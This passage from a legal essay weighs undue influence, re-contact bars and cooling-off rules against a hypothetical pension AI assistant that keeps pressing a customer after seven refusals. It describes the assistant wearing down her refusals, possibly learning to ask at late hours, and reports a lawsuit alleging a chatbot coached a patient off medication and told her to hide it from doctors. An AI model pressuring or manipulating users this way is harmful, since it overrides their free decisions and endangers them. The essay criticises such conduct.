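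The second step comes from *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), in which a woman had given away almost all her property. Lord Justice Lindley said that the recipient must justify a gift if it is too large to explain by friendship, charity or "other ordinary motives on which ordinary men act". Lord Nicholls refused to drop the requirement that the gift be hard to explain in this way, because without it courts would have to treat every Christmas present from a child to a parent as suspect. The recipient needs a better explanation the worse the transaction is for the vulnerable person.

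The third step shifts only the burden of producing evidence. The complainant still has to prove her case overall, but she may be able to do so without direct evidence of pressure. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), a father in financial trouble got his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance towards his mortgage debts. Nobody could show that he had pressured them, but the children won because he never came to court to explain himself.

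#### Marta and the presumption

A pension company is not on the list of special relationships, so Marta would have to prove that she trusted it. Her seven refusals make this harder to prove, because the doctrine is meant for people who tend to go along with whatever the trusted person proposes. A customer who agreed at the first request because she always does what the assistant suggests would have a stronger claim than Marta, which is a strange result if the concern is persistence.

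Marta could reply that she trusted the assistant's facts but disagreed with its advice, and that she gave in once it had used those facts to rebut all her reasons. Variant C hurt her case under Wilde's test but would help it here, because asking an assistant to challenge her decisions about money is good evidence that she relied on it.

The second step is harder for her. People move their savings into managed funds every day, so unless this one is unusually expensive or risky for a retired nurse, the transfer is easy to explain. The fee cut in variant B makes it easier still. She could fairly argue that her change of mind after seven refusals needs explaining, but Lindley's test concerns the transaction and the motives for it, not the number of requests.

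If Marta gets past both steps anyway, the company has to produce evidence that she decided freely. A log that fits both her being convinced and her being worn down doesn't help it. So when nobody can tell which happened, she loses under the rule about wills but wins under the presumption. The company's case would be weakest in variant A, where all it can show is the same message eight times, and variant D, where the customer still doesn't like the fund.

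#### What independent advice can cure

An outside adviser would not necessarily protect the company. Lord Nicholls warned that a person may fully understand what she is doing and still be acting under someone's influence, so whether the advice freed her from that influence is a question of fact in each case. According to a summary in Estates Gazette, a solicitor who advises a wife in this position must try to make sure she understands the transaction. He doesn't have to approve of the deal, and he needn't satisfy himself that nobody is influencing her unless he knows something special about the case.

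A solicitor who did only this for Marta would confirm that she understands the fees and the risks, which she has understood from the start. He might never learn that the assistant had asked her eight times. Advice would help her more if the adviser read the log, or at least asked why she had said no before. Even a brief conversation with someone who has nothing to sell could help, as long as the assistant stays quiet until it is over.

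### A resignation in California

A claim of undue influence can also succeed without proof of a relationship of trust, as in the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). In June 1964 the police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had been questioned, booked, and released on bail, and hadn't slept for 40 hours, when the district superintendent and his school principal came to his apartment.

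They told him that they had his best interests at heart, that he should resign at once, and that there was no time to see a lawyer. If he refused, they said, the district would suspend and dismiss him and publicise the arrest, but if he agreed, it would keep the arrest quiet and he could still find work elsewhere. He signed the resignation. A month later the criminal charges were dismissed, but the district wouldn't take him back.

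The court threw out most of his claims. The officials' threat wasn't duress, because the law obliged them to start dismissal proceedings. He hadn't shown fraud or mistake. He also had no relationship of trust with the officials, since an employer and employee negotiating an end to the job each have to look after themselves. But the court held that his story, if true, could amount to undue influence, and let the case go ahead without deciding whether the story was true.

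Marta's case partly resembles this one, because here the court found a possible claim that did not depend on a lie, an unlawful threat or a special relationship.

#### Weakness and force

The California Court of Appeal adapted Wilde's words about wills to contracts and divided undue influence into two elements, undue susceptibility and excessive pressure. Susceptibility can be as slight as a "lack of full vigor due to age", or can come from illness or emotional anguish.

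The opinion is not quite consistent about whether a complainant needs both elements. The court first describes them in combination, but then reasons that a great deal of one can make up for a lack of the other. Ordinary force can overcome a weak person's will, and extraordinary force can overcome a normal person's, so "the match is equally out of balance". The court admitted that few cases had been decided on the second element.

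Marta is competent and under no special strain, so she would have to rely on extraordinary force. The court described this as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", so explaining a contract very well is not enough to have it set aside. The experiments in which AI models out-persuaded champion debaters would probably not help her, since most people who changed their minds in them seem to have been convinced, at least for a while.

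Her better argument is that the assistant can outlast her. It is strongest in variants A and D, where repetition seems to have led her to say yes. In variant B the new fee was at least part of the reason she agreed, and in variant C she had asked for some of the pressure herself.

#### Seven signs of overpersuasion

The court listed seven features that often accompany excessive pressure and said persuasion may be excessive when several occur together. The table compares Odorizzi's account with Marta's original case.

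| Sign | Odorizzi | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | Straight after his release, without sleep | No, she can reply when she likes |
| Unusual place | His apartment | No, she uses the assistant for her pension anyway |
| Insistent demand to finish at once | He had to resign immediately | No |
| Extreme emphasis on what delay will cost | Dismissal and publicity | No, unless it dwells on the growth she is missing |
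| Several persuaders against one person | Superintendent and principal | No, though one assistant can produce as many arguments as a team |
| No outside advisers | He faced them alone | Yes, if she talks to nobody else |
| Statements that there is no time for advice | No time to consult a lawyer | No |

At most one of the seven signs clearly fits a persistent assistant. Three are about haste, and an assistant that never hurries anyone avoids them. It can sincerely tell Marta to take all the time she needs, then write to her again on Thursday. The list mostly doesn't cover this because it describes people who get a yes by leaving no time to think.

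Some of the signs could still apply to AI in a different form. One of the cases the court cited, *Moore v. Moore*, concerned a pregnant widow whose husband's family visited her a day or two after his funeral. Four of them persuaded her to sign over her interest in his estate to his children from an earlier marriage. The business could have waited for weeks, so the judges concluded that the family had chosen a time when she was likely to give in. They added that the family could probably explain any other reason for the timing. An assistant that adapts to its users might learn to ask them late at night, when they agree more often, without anyone at the company choosing that hour. It would be reasonable to ask the company to explain the timing too.

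*OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports on an October 2026 lawsuit in which Bowen Wan's parents allege that, before her death, GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide the plan from her doctors. If a sales assistant discouraged a customer from talking to her family or an adviser, the sixth sign would count much more heavily against it than if she merely had no adviser.

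#### Closer precedents

The nearest precedent for variant D is probably *Weger v. Rocha*, another case that the court cited. An agent spent two hours persuading a woman to give up her injury claims for a fairly small sum while she lay in hospital in a cast, in pain and very distressed. She signed to end the interview, and the court in her case found undue influence. Marta also says yes in order to end the conversation, but she isn't in pain, and she can put her phone down.

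In *Fyan v. McNutt*, a land broker arrived with four other people at one in the morning and told a landowner that a deal would collapse unless she signed a commission agreement on the spot. She asked to wait until the next day. The Michigan Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement, and haste was again a large part of the reason.

Two other cases on the list did involve repeated asking, one the "constant importuning of a senile husband" and the other the "persistent nagging" of an elderly spouse. But the court cited them to illustrate susceptibility, so they offer little support to a healthy person whose only complaint is nagging.

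#### How the officials could have asked

The court also described how the officials could have sought the same resignation properly. They could have waited a day or two, called Odorizzi to the office during business hours, and explained the law and the charges they planned to file. They could then have mentioned resignation as an alternative, told him he was free to consult anyone he liked, and let him decide overnight. He would have faced the same unpleasant choice, but the court thought the difference between persuasion and excessive pressure lies largely in how the parties act.

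Marta's assistant satisfies nearly all of this. It contacts her at reasonable hours, explains the fund and its risks, and leaves her free to take advice. But the court didn't consider an official who does everything right except that, after the teacher says no, he politely calls him back to the office seven more times.

Odorizzi claimed that he would never have resigned if the officials had behaved properly, but nobody could be certain of that. We have evidence in Marta's case, because the assistant's first request was proper and she refused it. A later argument may have given her a good reason to reconsider. But if the eighth message told her nothing that mattered to her, she would probably still have refused without the pressure.

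#### Ordinary second thoughts

The court did not want to give everyone a way out of a bad bargain. People who are briefly persuaded against their better judgment must live with the result. A woman who buys a dress on impulse can't return it just because a friend tells her it is unfashionable and the saleswoman was charming. A man who buys desert land, hoping it will become the next Palm Springs, has to keep it even if no city develops there.

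Under this rule, a customer whose enthusiasm fades within a week of an AI convincing her has only changed her mind. Undue influence depends on how she came to agree, so it can't help her if she agreed for reasons she found good at the time. To get out of the transfer without proving pressure, she would need something like a statutory right to cancel.

### Whose influence is it?

It is unclear whether Marta's trust in the assistant is also trust in the company. Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, doubts that undue influence extends easily to AI, partly because the decided cases involve relationships between humans. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, also note that courts generally apply the doctrine to influence between humans, while AI assistants are not sentient and serve purposes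 that humans define.

Those purposes are a good reason to look beyond the software to the company that runs it. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that existing law, such as the rules on agency and corporate responsibility, can already attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it. If Marta had dealt with a human adviser at the pension company, nobody would expect her to claim only against the adviser. The company chose what the assistant would sell and how often it could ask, and the company holds the money.

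A court would still have to find that she placed the right kind of trust in the assistant. *AI Companions and Family Law* argues that people have a relationship with an AI companion that they don't have with, say, a driverless car, and that this attachment makes them vulnerable. A pension assistant inspires less affection than a companion, but Lord Nicholls didn't ask about affection. Someone who lets an assistant handle her pension for years could well depend on it for her financial affairs without being fond of it.

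Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would go further and impose fiduciary duties on whoever deploys an AI system. These are the strict duties of loyalty that a trustee or solicitor owes, and they would cover only what the system had in practice undertaken to do. Marks thinks that courts can impose them without new legislation, and that companies shouldn't be able to escape them through standard terms of service.

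This seems right about small print, since a company that presents its assistant as a trusted guide can't fairly deny the relationship there. But if every message about the fund began with a notice that the assistant was now selling and not advising, Marta might trust it less. That would weaken her claim based on trust, though she could still complain about the number of messages.

The company's lack of bad intent might not protect it either. In *Allcard v Skinner*, Lord Justice Cotton distinguished cases where someone did wrong from those where the court steps in to prevent the abuse of a relationship, even though the recipient did nothing wrongful. A company whose assistant had learned to be relentless without being told to could fall into the second group.

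### Changing the law for machines

Faraoni is mainly concerned with influence that people don't notice. He imagines a man who sleeps badly but distrusts pills. A company that sells them builds a profile of the man from his data and learns that he buys things to keep his baby safe. It then feeds him true news stories about tired parents who had accidents. One day his smartwatch records a very bad night, and he has a long drive with the baby ahead. Just before he leaves, the company shows him an advertisement with the message that a strong man sleeps well to protect his family. He buys the pills at a fair price.

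Faraoni argues that undue influence can't help this man. He never noticed the company influencing him, so he didn't have the kind of relationship with the company that the doctrine requires, and an ordinary purchase does not call for an explanation. The related doctrine of unconscionability can't help him either, because it requires a bargain so unfair that it shocks the court. The underlying problem is that contract law ignores a person's motive for agreeing, which is what the technology influences.

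His solution is to make the motive relevant when an AI has manipulated someone into a contract, and to treat the contract as "para-void", a new category between void and voidable. This would protect people like the man with the pills, who falls outside Wilde's test because he is convinced. But courts would have to find out why a person agreed and how much of the reason came from the AI, and the evidence on late yeses suggests that this is difficult even with a complete log.

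The objection about unnoticed influence doesn't apply to Marta, who reads every message and knows the assistant's goal. Faraoni contrasts AI with a seller in an open market, whose personal questions put the buyer on guard. Marta's case falls between the two, because she can see that the assistant is answering her objections but may not realise that each one helps it choose what to try next. His point about ordinary purchases fully applies to her, and applies even more to someone who gives in to daily requests for a small subscription.

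English law also offers more protection against visible pressure. Faraoni cites decisions in which courts found undue influence in harassment, fear of confrontation and moral blackmail. A long enough series of unwanted messages could count as harassment. A claimant who can prove actual pressure doesn't need to show that the transaction calls for an explanation.

*AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026), an article in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, points out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits this kind of manipulation but doesn't apply in the UK. British courts may therefore have to decide, without much help from legislation, whether the resulting contracts are valid.

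Cheong and Zou look instead to statutes on unconscionable dealing. Australian consumer law can treat a whole "system of conduct" as unconscionable, and American commercial law allows a sliding scale, so a very unfair process can make a contract unconscionable even if its terms are only somewhat unfair. Both ideas suit persistent software better than the older doctrines do. A court examining the system could ask why the assistant keeps writing to thousands of customers who have said no, without having to work out what Marta was thinking. On a sliding scale, it might also find the sale of a slightly overpriced fund unconscionable if the company had pushed it hard enough.

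Most of this remains theory. *When AI causes harm* (Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum, 2026) describes plaintiffs suing AI developers for negligence and product liability over chatbots that allegedly worsened mental health crises. Those plaintiffs seek compensation for an injury, whereas undue influence would give Marta a chance to undo the transfer and get her money back.

### What happens to the yes

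A will obtained by undue influence was never valid, while a contract obtained that way is only voidable. Contract law therefore comes close to Ferzan's view that the yes counts but the asker may not profit from it. Lord Justice Cotton gave the same reason in 1887, saying that nobody may keep "any benefit arising from his own fraud or wrongful act".

Legal scholars disagree about what the doctrine is for, much as philosophers disagree about pestering. Faraoni reports that Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin base it on the complainant's impaired consent, while Rick Bigwood bases it on the other party's exploitation of her. Marta has a better case if Bigwood is right, because it is easier to show that the company behaved badly than that she lost the ability to decide.

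Treating the contract as voidable also protects outsiders. In the House of Lords appeals, the wives had to argue that the banks were on notice of their husbands' undue influence, and Lord Bingham wanted lenders that followed the right procedures to be reasonably confident that they could enforce their security. A bank that innocently carried out Marta's transfer would be in a similar position, and her claim would be against the pension company.

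A person can lose the right to set a contract aside by confirming it after the pressure has ended, or by waiting so long that she appears to have accepted it. If Marta agreed only to get some peace, she may put off another argument with the company, and the longer she waits, the harder it becomes to undo her agreement.

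## Rules that stop a refused request from being repeated

If the assistant had stopped after Marta's first no, she would not have to prove anything about her state of mind. Several bodies of law try to make askers stop by imposing a *re-contact bar*, a rule that forbids repeating a refused request, either for a set time or permanently. A court hearing a claim of undue influence must decide whether someone overpowered a person's will. Under a re-contact bar, it only has to find that the person refused and that the asker asked again while the bar applied.

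A re-contact bar creates a legal duty not to ask again after a refusal, whether or not there is also a moral one. How much it protects someone depends on what counts as a refusal, what the asker may not do afterward, how long the bar lasts, and what allows the asker to raise the matter again. The rules differ most on what counts as a refusal, because a person can decline a fund without declining to hear more about it.

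### At the door

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005) blacklists sales practices that are always unfair, so nobody has to show that they affected the customer's decision. One entry covers a seller who visits someone's home, "ignoring the consumer's request to leave or not to return". The entry sets no time limit, and its only exception is for enforcing a contract where national law justifies the visit.

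Australian law is more exact. According to the Fitzroy Legal Service, the occupier, anyone acting with the occupier's authority, or the customer can order a seller to leave at once. If the customer asks, the seller may not contact her for a similar purpose for at least 30 days. So if Marta's son sent a salesman away on his own initiative, the salesman would have to go but could apparently return the next day to try Marta. The 30-day bar applies to selling for the same company, according to Lawpath's *Door to Door Sales*, so an agent who works for two companies could come back to sell for the other one. A "do not knock" sticker also obliges sellers to leave, according to the Queensland Law Handbook.

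The European and Australian rules both depend on the person asking the seller to leave. Someone who says "No thanks, I don't want solar panels" has refused the sale but hasn't told the seller to go, and a polite person may never do so. Marta refused the transfer seven times but never told the assistant to stop, so these rules might not have protected her even from a salesman on her doorstep.

### On the telephone

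Americans can refuse most sales calls in advance by adding their number to the National Do Not Call Registry, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened in 2003. Registration doesn't expire, but it doesn't stop calls from charities, political campaigns and survey firms, or from a company that has sold the person something in the past 18 months. Marta's pension company could therefore phone her even if she had registered.

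It would have to stop if she told it directly not to call again. Under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, such a request lasts five years, while the FTC's rule sets no end date. The FTC also forbids telemarketers from calling someone "repeatedly or continuously" intending to annoy, abuse or harass them.

Calls made with AI voices face a stricter rule, because the company needs consent before its first call instead of only having to stop when asked. A 1991 law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, generally requires callers to get a person's consent before they use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and for marketing calls the consent must be in writing. In February 2024, a few weeks after calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The person called can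 sue for $500 a call, or up to three times that if the caller broke the law knowingly. Courts could still reject the FCC's reading, because the US Supreme Court held in 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the agency's interpretation of the Act.

None of these American rules seems to cover an assistant that writes to Marta through the company's own software. The European blacklist fits her case better, because another of its entries forbids "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, fax, email "or other remote media". She wouldn't need to have told the assistant to stop if a court accepted that its messages were unwanted. The entry sets no threshold for persistence. Eight requests in three weeks, seven of them after a refusal, could well qualify, but the company could argue that a customer who keeps replying hasn't made her wishes clear.

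#### Seven calls in seven days

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* limits how often US debt collectors can phone someone about a debt. A collector is presumed to violate it by calling more than seven times in seven days, or by calling within seven days of a conversation with the person about that debt. These limits apply even before the person refuses.

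A single conversation therefore uses up the week's allowance, while seven unanswered calls are acceptable. This works fairly well for limiting adaptive persuasion, because an asker learns a lot more from a reply than from an unanswered call. Marta answered every message, so under the same limits the assistant could have had at most four conversations with her in three weeks, instead of eight.

Even if a collector stays under the limits, someone can still prove harassment by showing, for example, that all seven calls came on one day, or that the person had already refused to pay or said they didn't want to hear about the debt again. The CFPB also considers the combined effect of calls and other messages, so seven unanswered calls plus a stream of unsolicited emails will probably count as harassment. Courts assume that collectors intend the natural consequences of their actions. An equivalent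 rule for AI systems would make it harder for a company to excuse an assistant that had learned to persist without being told to.

A collector can also justify an extra call, for example if it answers a question the person asked or warns them that another company will charge a late fee tomorrow. But a warning helps justify the call only if time is short and the collector doesn't control the harm. The fee cut in variant B of Marta's case would fail a similar test, because her pension company sets the fees. If the company announced that the lower fee was available only until Friday, it would have created the urgency itself.

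### Nagging as a design

Software designers call repeated asking "nagging". Deceptive Patterns' *Nagging*, an entry in an online catalogue of manipulative designs, compares it to a tax on users who don't want to do what the provider wants. Each interruption takes a little time and attention, until the user may decide that giving in is easier than continuing to refuse. This closely resembles the argument that persistence can make a yes invalid by making refusal burdensome.

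In the entry's example, Instagram spent months in 2018 asking users to turn on notifications. The only alternative to accepting was a button marked "Not Now", so users could postpone the request but not refuse it. A rule that bars repeated requests only after a refusal doesn't protect people who have no way to refuse.

The EU's Digital Markets Act limits how often very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, may ask users for consent to combine their personal data across services. If a user refuses or withdraws consent, the gatekeeper may not repeat its request for the same purpose "more than once within a period of one year", as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. The limit applies even if the user doesn't ask for the prompts to stop. However, the clause sets no minimum wait before the one permitted repeat, so it could apparently come the next morning.

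California residents can tell a business to stop selling or sharing their personal information, and the business must then wait at least 12 months before asking them to allow it again (*Cal. Civ. Code § 1798.135*). The period starts on the date of the request, according to the regulation reproduced in Prighter's *Requests to Opt-out of Sale/Sharing*. The resident can end it early by consenting on their own initiative. The state's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2022), said its rules were meant to let people exercise these choices "without undue burden" and to protect them from deceptive or harassing conduct.

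The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidelines on specific practices, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups. The Act does not ban this practice separately or limit how many times a platform may ask. The prohibition also excludes anything already covered by EU consumer law or data protection law, so it does not apply to most sales messages and cookie banners.

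#### The fight over cookie banners

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would make a website wait six months after a visitor refuses cookies before asking again for the same purpose. It would also require sites to obey an automatic signal from the visitor's browser, so people could refuse every site at once, much as the do-not-call registry lets them refuse many sellers.

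The member states agreed on a weaker version on 21 October 2026. It drops the browser signal and, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, cuts the wait to four months. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that it does require sites to let visitors refuse with one click, which would get rid of the "Not Now" problem.

The rule is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides then have to negotiate. Member states would have 24 months after the final text takes effect to write the rule into national law, so it is unlikely to bind many websites before 2029.

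*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany found even a four-month wait too long, considered three months enough, and wanted exceptions that would let sites ask sooner. Business groups had already asked for changes to the six-month version in a joint position published by the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026). Their resistance suggests that they expect repeated prompts to produce many more yeses.

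### When a suspect asks for a lawyer

Breaking any of these rules can bring a penalty, but the yes usually remains valid. European consumers can sometimes end a contract they made because of an unfair practice, but the contract remains valid unless they do. American law on police questioning goes further and treats the yes itself as invalid.

In 1976, Arizona police stopped questioning Robert Edwards about a robbery and a murder when he said he wanted a lawyer. The next morning, two detectives came to the jail, and a guard told Edwards he had to talk to them. The detectives read him his rights again, and he agreed to talk and incriminated himself.

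In *Edwards v. Arizona* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution could not rely on what Edwards told the police after he had asked for a lawyer. Once a suspect in custody has asked for a lawyer, the police must not question him without one unless he starts the conversation himself. If they do, courts presume that any waiver of his rights is invalid, even if the police read him his rights again and he understood them perfectly.

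The Court has since explained that the rule is meant to stop police from "badgering" a suspect into giving up a right he has already claimed. A suspect who asks for a lawyer has indicated that he doesn't feel able to face questioning alone. If he agrees to talk only after the police return, he has more likely given in to the pressure of custody than freely changed his mind.

An auditor reading Marta's log would likewise treat each earlier refusal as a reason to doubt the final yes, but she might change her mind after learning more about Marta. The Court turned this inference into a fixed rule, which applies even to a suspect who really did change his mind overnight. It accepted the loss of some voluntary confessions so that courts would not have to decide case by case whether a confession was voluntary.

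This reasoning supports the exception for suspects who start the conversation. If Edwards had called the detectives back himself, his willingness to talk would have been better evidence of what he wanted. Similarly, the company could trust Marta's yes more if she had returned to the subject on her own.

There are two reasons not to apply the rule directly to Marta. She can put her phone down, whereas Edwards was in jail and thought he had no choice about meeting the detectives. He also did more than refuse. In *Michigan v. Mosley* (1975), a man under arrest said he didn't want to answer questions about some robberies, and the police stopped. About two hours later, another detective read him his rights again and asked about a murder. The Supreme Court allowed his answers as evidence, because the police had respected his refusal and then raised a different matter. American law therefore protects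 "I want help with this decision" more strongly than "no", and Marta has only said no. (Her assistant, of course, came back about the *same* matter.)

#### How long the effect lasts

Michael Shatzer was in prison in 2003 when a detective tried to question him about another crime. He asked for a lawyer, and the detective left. In 2006 a different detective came, and Shatzer agreed to talk and made damaging admissions.

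In *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010), the Supreme Court let the prosecution use Shatzer's statements. It held that the presumption ends once a suspect has been out of police custody for 14 days, and that Shatzer's return to ordinary prison life counted as leaving custody. Justice Scalia wrote that two weeks gives a suspect time to talk to friends and lawyers and to "shake off any residual coercive effects of his prior custody".

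Two justices disagreed with the 14-day rule for opposite reasons. Justice Thomas thought the number was arbitrary and would have ended the presumption as soon as custody ended. Justice Stevens thought 14 days might not be enough. A suspect who asks for a lawyer, never gets one, and then faces more questions may decide there is no point in asking again, and two weeks at home won't necessarily change his mind.

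Stevens's objection applies to any fixed wait between requests. If Marta knows that the assistant will ask again every 14 days until she agrees, the breaks give her some rest, but her refusal still doesn't end the requests.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What counts as a refusal | What the asker may not do | For how long | What reopens the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, doorstep | Asking the seller to leave or not return | Stay or return | No fixed end | Enforcing a contract, if national law justifies it |
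| Australia, doorstep | The customer asks the seller to leave | Stay, or contact her for a similar purpose | 30 days | The end of the period |
| US, sales calls | Telling the company not to call | Make further sales calls | Five years (FCC) or no fixed end (FTC) | The person's consent |
| EU, phone and online sales | Anything that shows the messages are unwanted | Persist | No fixed end | Enforcing a contract, if national law justifies it |
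| US, debt collection | No refusal needed | Call more than seven times, or call after a conversation | Seven days | The person's consent, or a good reason for the call |
| EU, gatekeepers' data requests | Refusing or withdrawing consent | Ask more than once more for the same purpose | One year | The end of the period |
| California, data sales | Opting out | Ask for permission again | 12 months | The end of the period, or the person's own consent |
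| EU, platform design | A choice already made | Ask so often that it seriously impairs free decisions | No fixed end | Not specified |
| EU, cookies (proposal) | Refusing consent | Ask again for the same purpose | Four months | The end of the period |
| US, police questioning | Asking for a lawyer while in custody | Question the suspect without one | Until 14 days after custody ends | The suspect starts the conversation |

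The rules for doorstep sellers and telemarketers that have a clear trigger apply only after a person refuses further contact, while the rules on data prompts apply once a person refuses the request itself. This is probably because a banner offers a choice between yes and no, and software can record the answer at once, while a salesman who hears "not today" has to interpret it.

A conversational assistant falls between the two. When Marta says she is afraid of a crash, she could be refusing, asking a question, or inviting reassurance. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Davis v. United States* (1994), where it decided that a suspect's remark, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer," was too ambiguous to count as a request for one. That approach favours the asker, and would be especially lenient towards an assistant that could simply ask Marta whether she meant no.

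### Why use a number?

Justice Scalia argued for 14 days because police need to know in advance when they may resume questioning. Companies also need to know when they may repeat a request, and a programmer can implement a 30-day wait far more easily than a ban on being "persistent". A fixed limit also makes violations easy to prove. An official can count the messages in Marta's log without finding out why she agreed, and can do the same for thousands of other customers who lost too little to be worth a lawsuit.

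The table shows how much the choice of number matters. It reuses the made-up chances of a yes to any one request, 60% for customers who want the fund and 10% for those who don't. It assumes that the asker makes a first request, is refused, and asks again as soon as the rule allows, every time, for a year. Each likelihood ratio compares the two groups' chances of saying yes at least once.

| Limit after a refusal | Requests in a year | Unwilling customers who agree at least once | Likelihood ratio |
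|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 10% | 6.0 |
| Six months, or one repeat a year | 2 | 19% | 4.4 |
| Four months | 3 | 27% | 3.5 |
| 30 days | 13 | 75% | 1.3 |
| Seven days | 53 | over 99% | 1.0 |

On these assumptions, waits of four and six months differ only modestly, but with a 30-day wait, a yes is nearly worthless as evidence. The model leaves out any tendency for longer waits to make answers more considered, so it may understate the benefit of waiting. It also assumes that the asker never gives up, which is easy for software but unlikely for a door-to-door salesman.

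Numerical limits also have drawbacks. Some are arbitrary. The periods of three, four and six months in the cookie debate look like positions in a negotiation, and Rudl reports that Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the change beforehand. People can also treat a limit as an allowance. If nobody answers, a debt collector can phone someone seven times every week, or 364 times a year, without exceeding the weekly limit.

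A fixed wait also blocks requests that people would welcome. If the fund's fees halved a week after Marta refused, she might well want to know, but a rule like California's would stop the company from asking again for almost a year. The rule could let the company tell her about the change without asking for anything, but a persuasive enough announcement is hard to tell apart from a request.

The hardest problem for a rule that sets a numerical limit on repeat requests is deciding what counts as the same request. The law firm Osborne Clarke finds the Commission's six-month wait convincing in principle but questions how courts will interpret "the same purpose". If they read it narrowly, an assistant could ask Marta about the managed fund on Monday and a nearly identical one on Thursday. A broad reading might force the company to stay silent about all its products. Draft EU guidelines from October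 2025 on the gatekeeper rule would cover "slightly altered requests", according to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*. That would close the loophole, but someone would have to judge which changes are slight. Adaptive persuasion makes this harder because the assistant changes its approach every time. A sensible test would look at what the company wants permission to do, whatever argument it gives.

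Under the debt-collection rule, the number of calls creates a presumption about whether the collector complied, but either side can rebut it with evidence that the count is misleading. The collector and the regulator can therefore usually just count the calls. This seems better than a rigid limit, although it is more expensive when someone disputes the presumption.

### Free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits a legislature's power to ban all uninvited appeals. The city of Struthers, Ohio, made it an offence to ring residents' doorbells to hand out leaflets, and fined Thelma Martin, a Jehovah's Witness, $10 for inviting people to a religious meeting. In *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it took the decision away from householders, some of whom might have wanted the leaflet. The Court added that a city could punish people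 who call at a home after the householder has told them to stay away.

Religious and political visitors still have strong protection, more than sellers do. In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule that required door-to-door canvassers to get a permit. In *Breard v. Alexandria* (1951), a case about magazine subscriptions, the Court upheld a ban on uninvited door-to-door selling.

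Laws that leave the decision to each person are easier to defend in court. In *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail if they considered its advertisements sexually provocative. The Court said that nobody has a right to press even "good" ideas on "an unwilling recipient". A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to the do-not-call registry in 2004, because the registry blocks commercial calls only to people who have asked not to receive them.

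So a rule against contacting someone again after they refuse is much easier to defend than a general ban on asking. It also fits the moral case for such rules, because it upholds the person's authority without assuming that people need protection from arguments. A company would hardly gain a right to keep sending Marta its assistant's messages just by claiming that they are speech too.

Free-speech law also limits how legislatures can write exceptions. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political groups challenged the ban on automated calls to mobile phones because Congress had exempted calls to collect government-backed debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the exemption unlawfully favoured one kind of speech, but it struck down only the exemption. The ban stayed in place, so the groups still could not make their calls.

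### Do the bars work?

The best-known success is the do-not-call registry. In a Harris poll in early 2004, a few months after the registry took effect, 92% of the people who had signed up said they were getting fewer telemarketing calls. It worked less well later, because cheap internet calling let fraudulent callers ignore it from abroad. Complaints to the FTC fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, which may mean there were fewer unwanted calls, or partly that people had stopped reporting them.

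These figures count the calls people get, and good evidence on how well they decide is harder to find. It would be useful to know, for example, whether people who agree after a four-month wait are happier with their choice than those who agree after a week.

WEstjustice's *Knock it off* (2017), a report by an Australian community legal centre, found that many community workers who saw the harm from unsolicited selling wanted to ban it altogether, rather than rely on rules about how to sell. They thought salespeople who earn commission and work without supervision were too hard to regulate when their customers are vulnerable. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Penalties* lists a maximum penalty of $50,000 for a company that breaks the Australian rules, but a customer who wants to complain may have no evidence except her own account, which the salesman can dispute.

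Part of this objection is weaker for AI systems. A company whose assistant earns it money on every sale has the same incentive as a salesman on commission, but the assistant is easier to supervise. The company can program it to wait 30 days after a refusal before asking again, and can check the log to see whether it waited.

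## Cooling-off periods: time to take a yes back

A re-contact bar cannot help Marta once she has said yes. If she has second thoughts the next morning, she would have to prove how the messages affected her to cancel her yes for undue influence. Laws that provide a *cooling-off period* remove that burden by letting a person withdraw a yes within a fixed time, without giving a reason or paying a penalty. They protect people who were worn down, and also people who were convinced but then had ordinary second thoughts, whom the court in Odorizzi's case refused to rescue.

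### From notice to refund

The Federal Trade Commission's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* shows how the right works when a seller comes to someone's door:

1. When the buyer signs, the seller gives her a copy of the contract and two copies of a cancellation form, and also tells her aloud that she can cancel.
2. She has until midnight on the third business day after the sale. Saturdays count, but Sundays and federal holidays don't.
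3. To cancel, she sends back the form or any other written notice.
4. The seller has ten business days to refund her. She must let the seller collect the goods, but if nobody comes within 20 days she can keep them.

The seller can't write a waiver of the right to cancel into the contract, or sell the buyer's debt to a finance company before the fifth business day ends.

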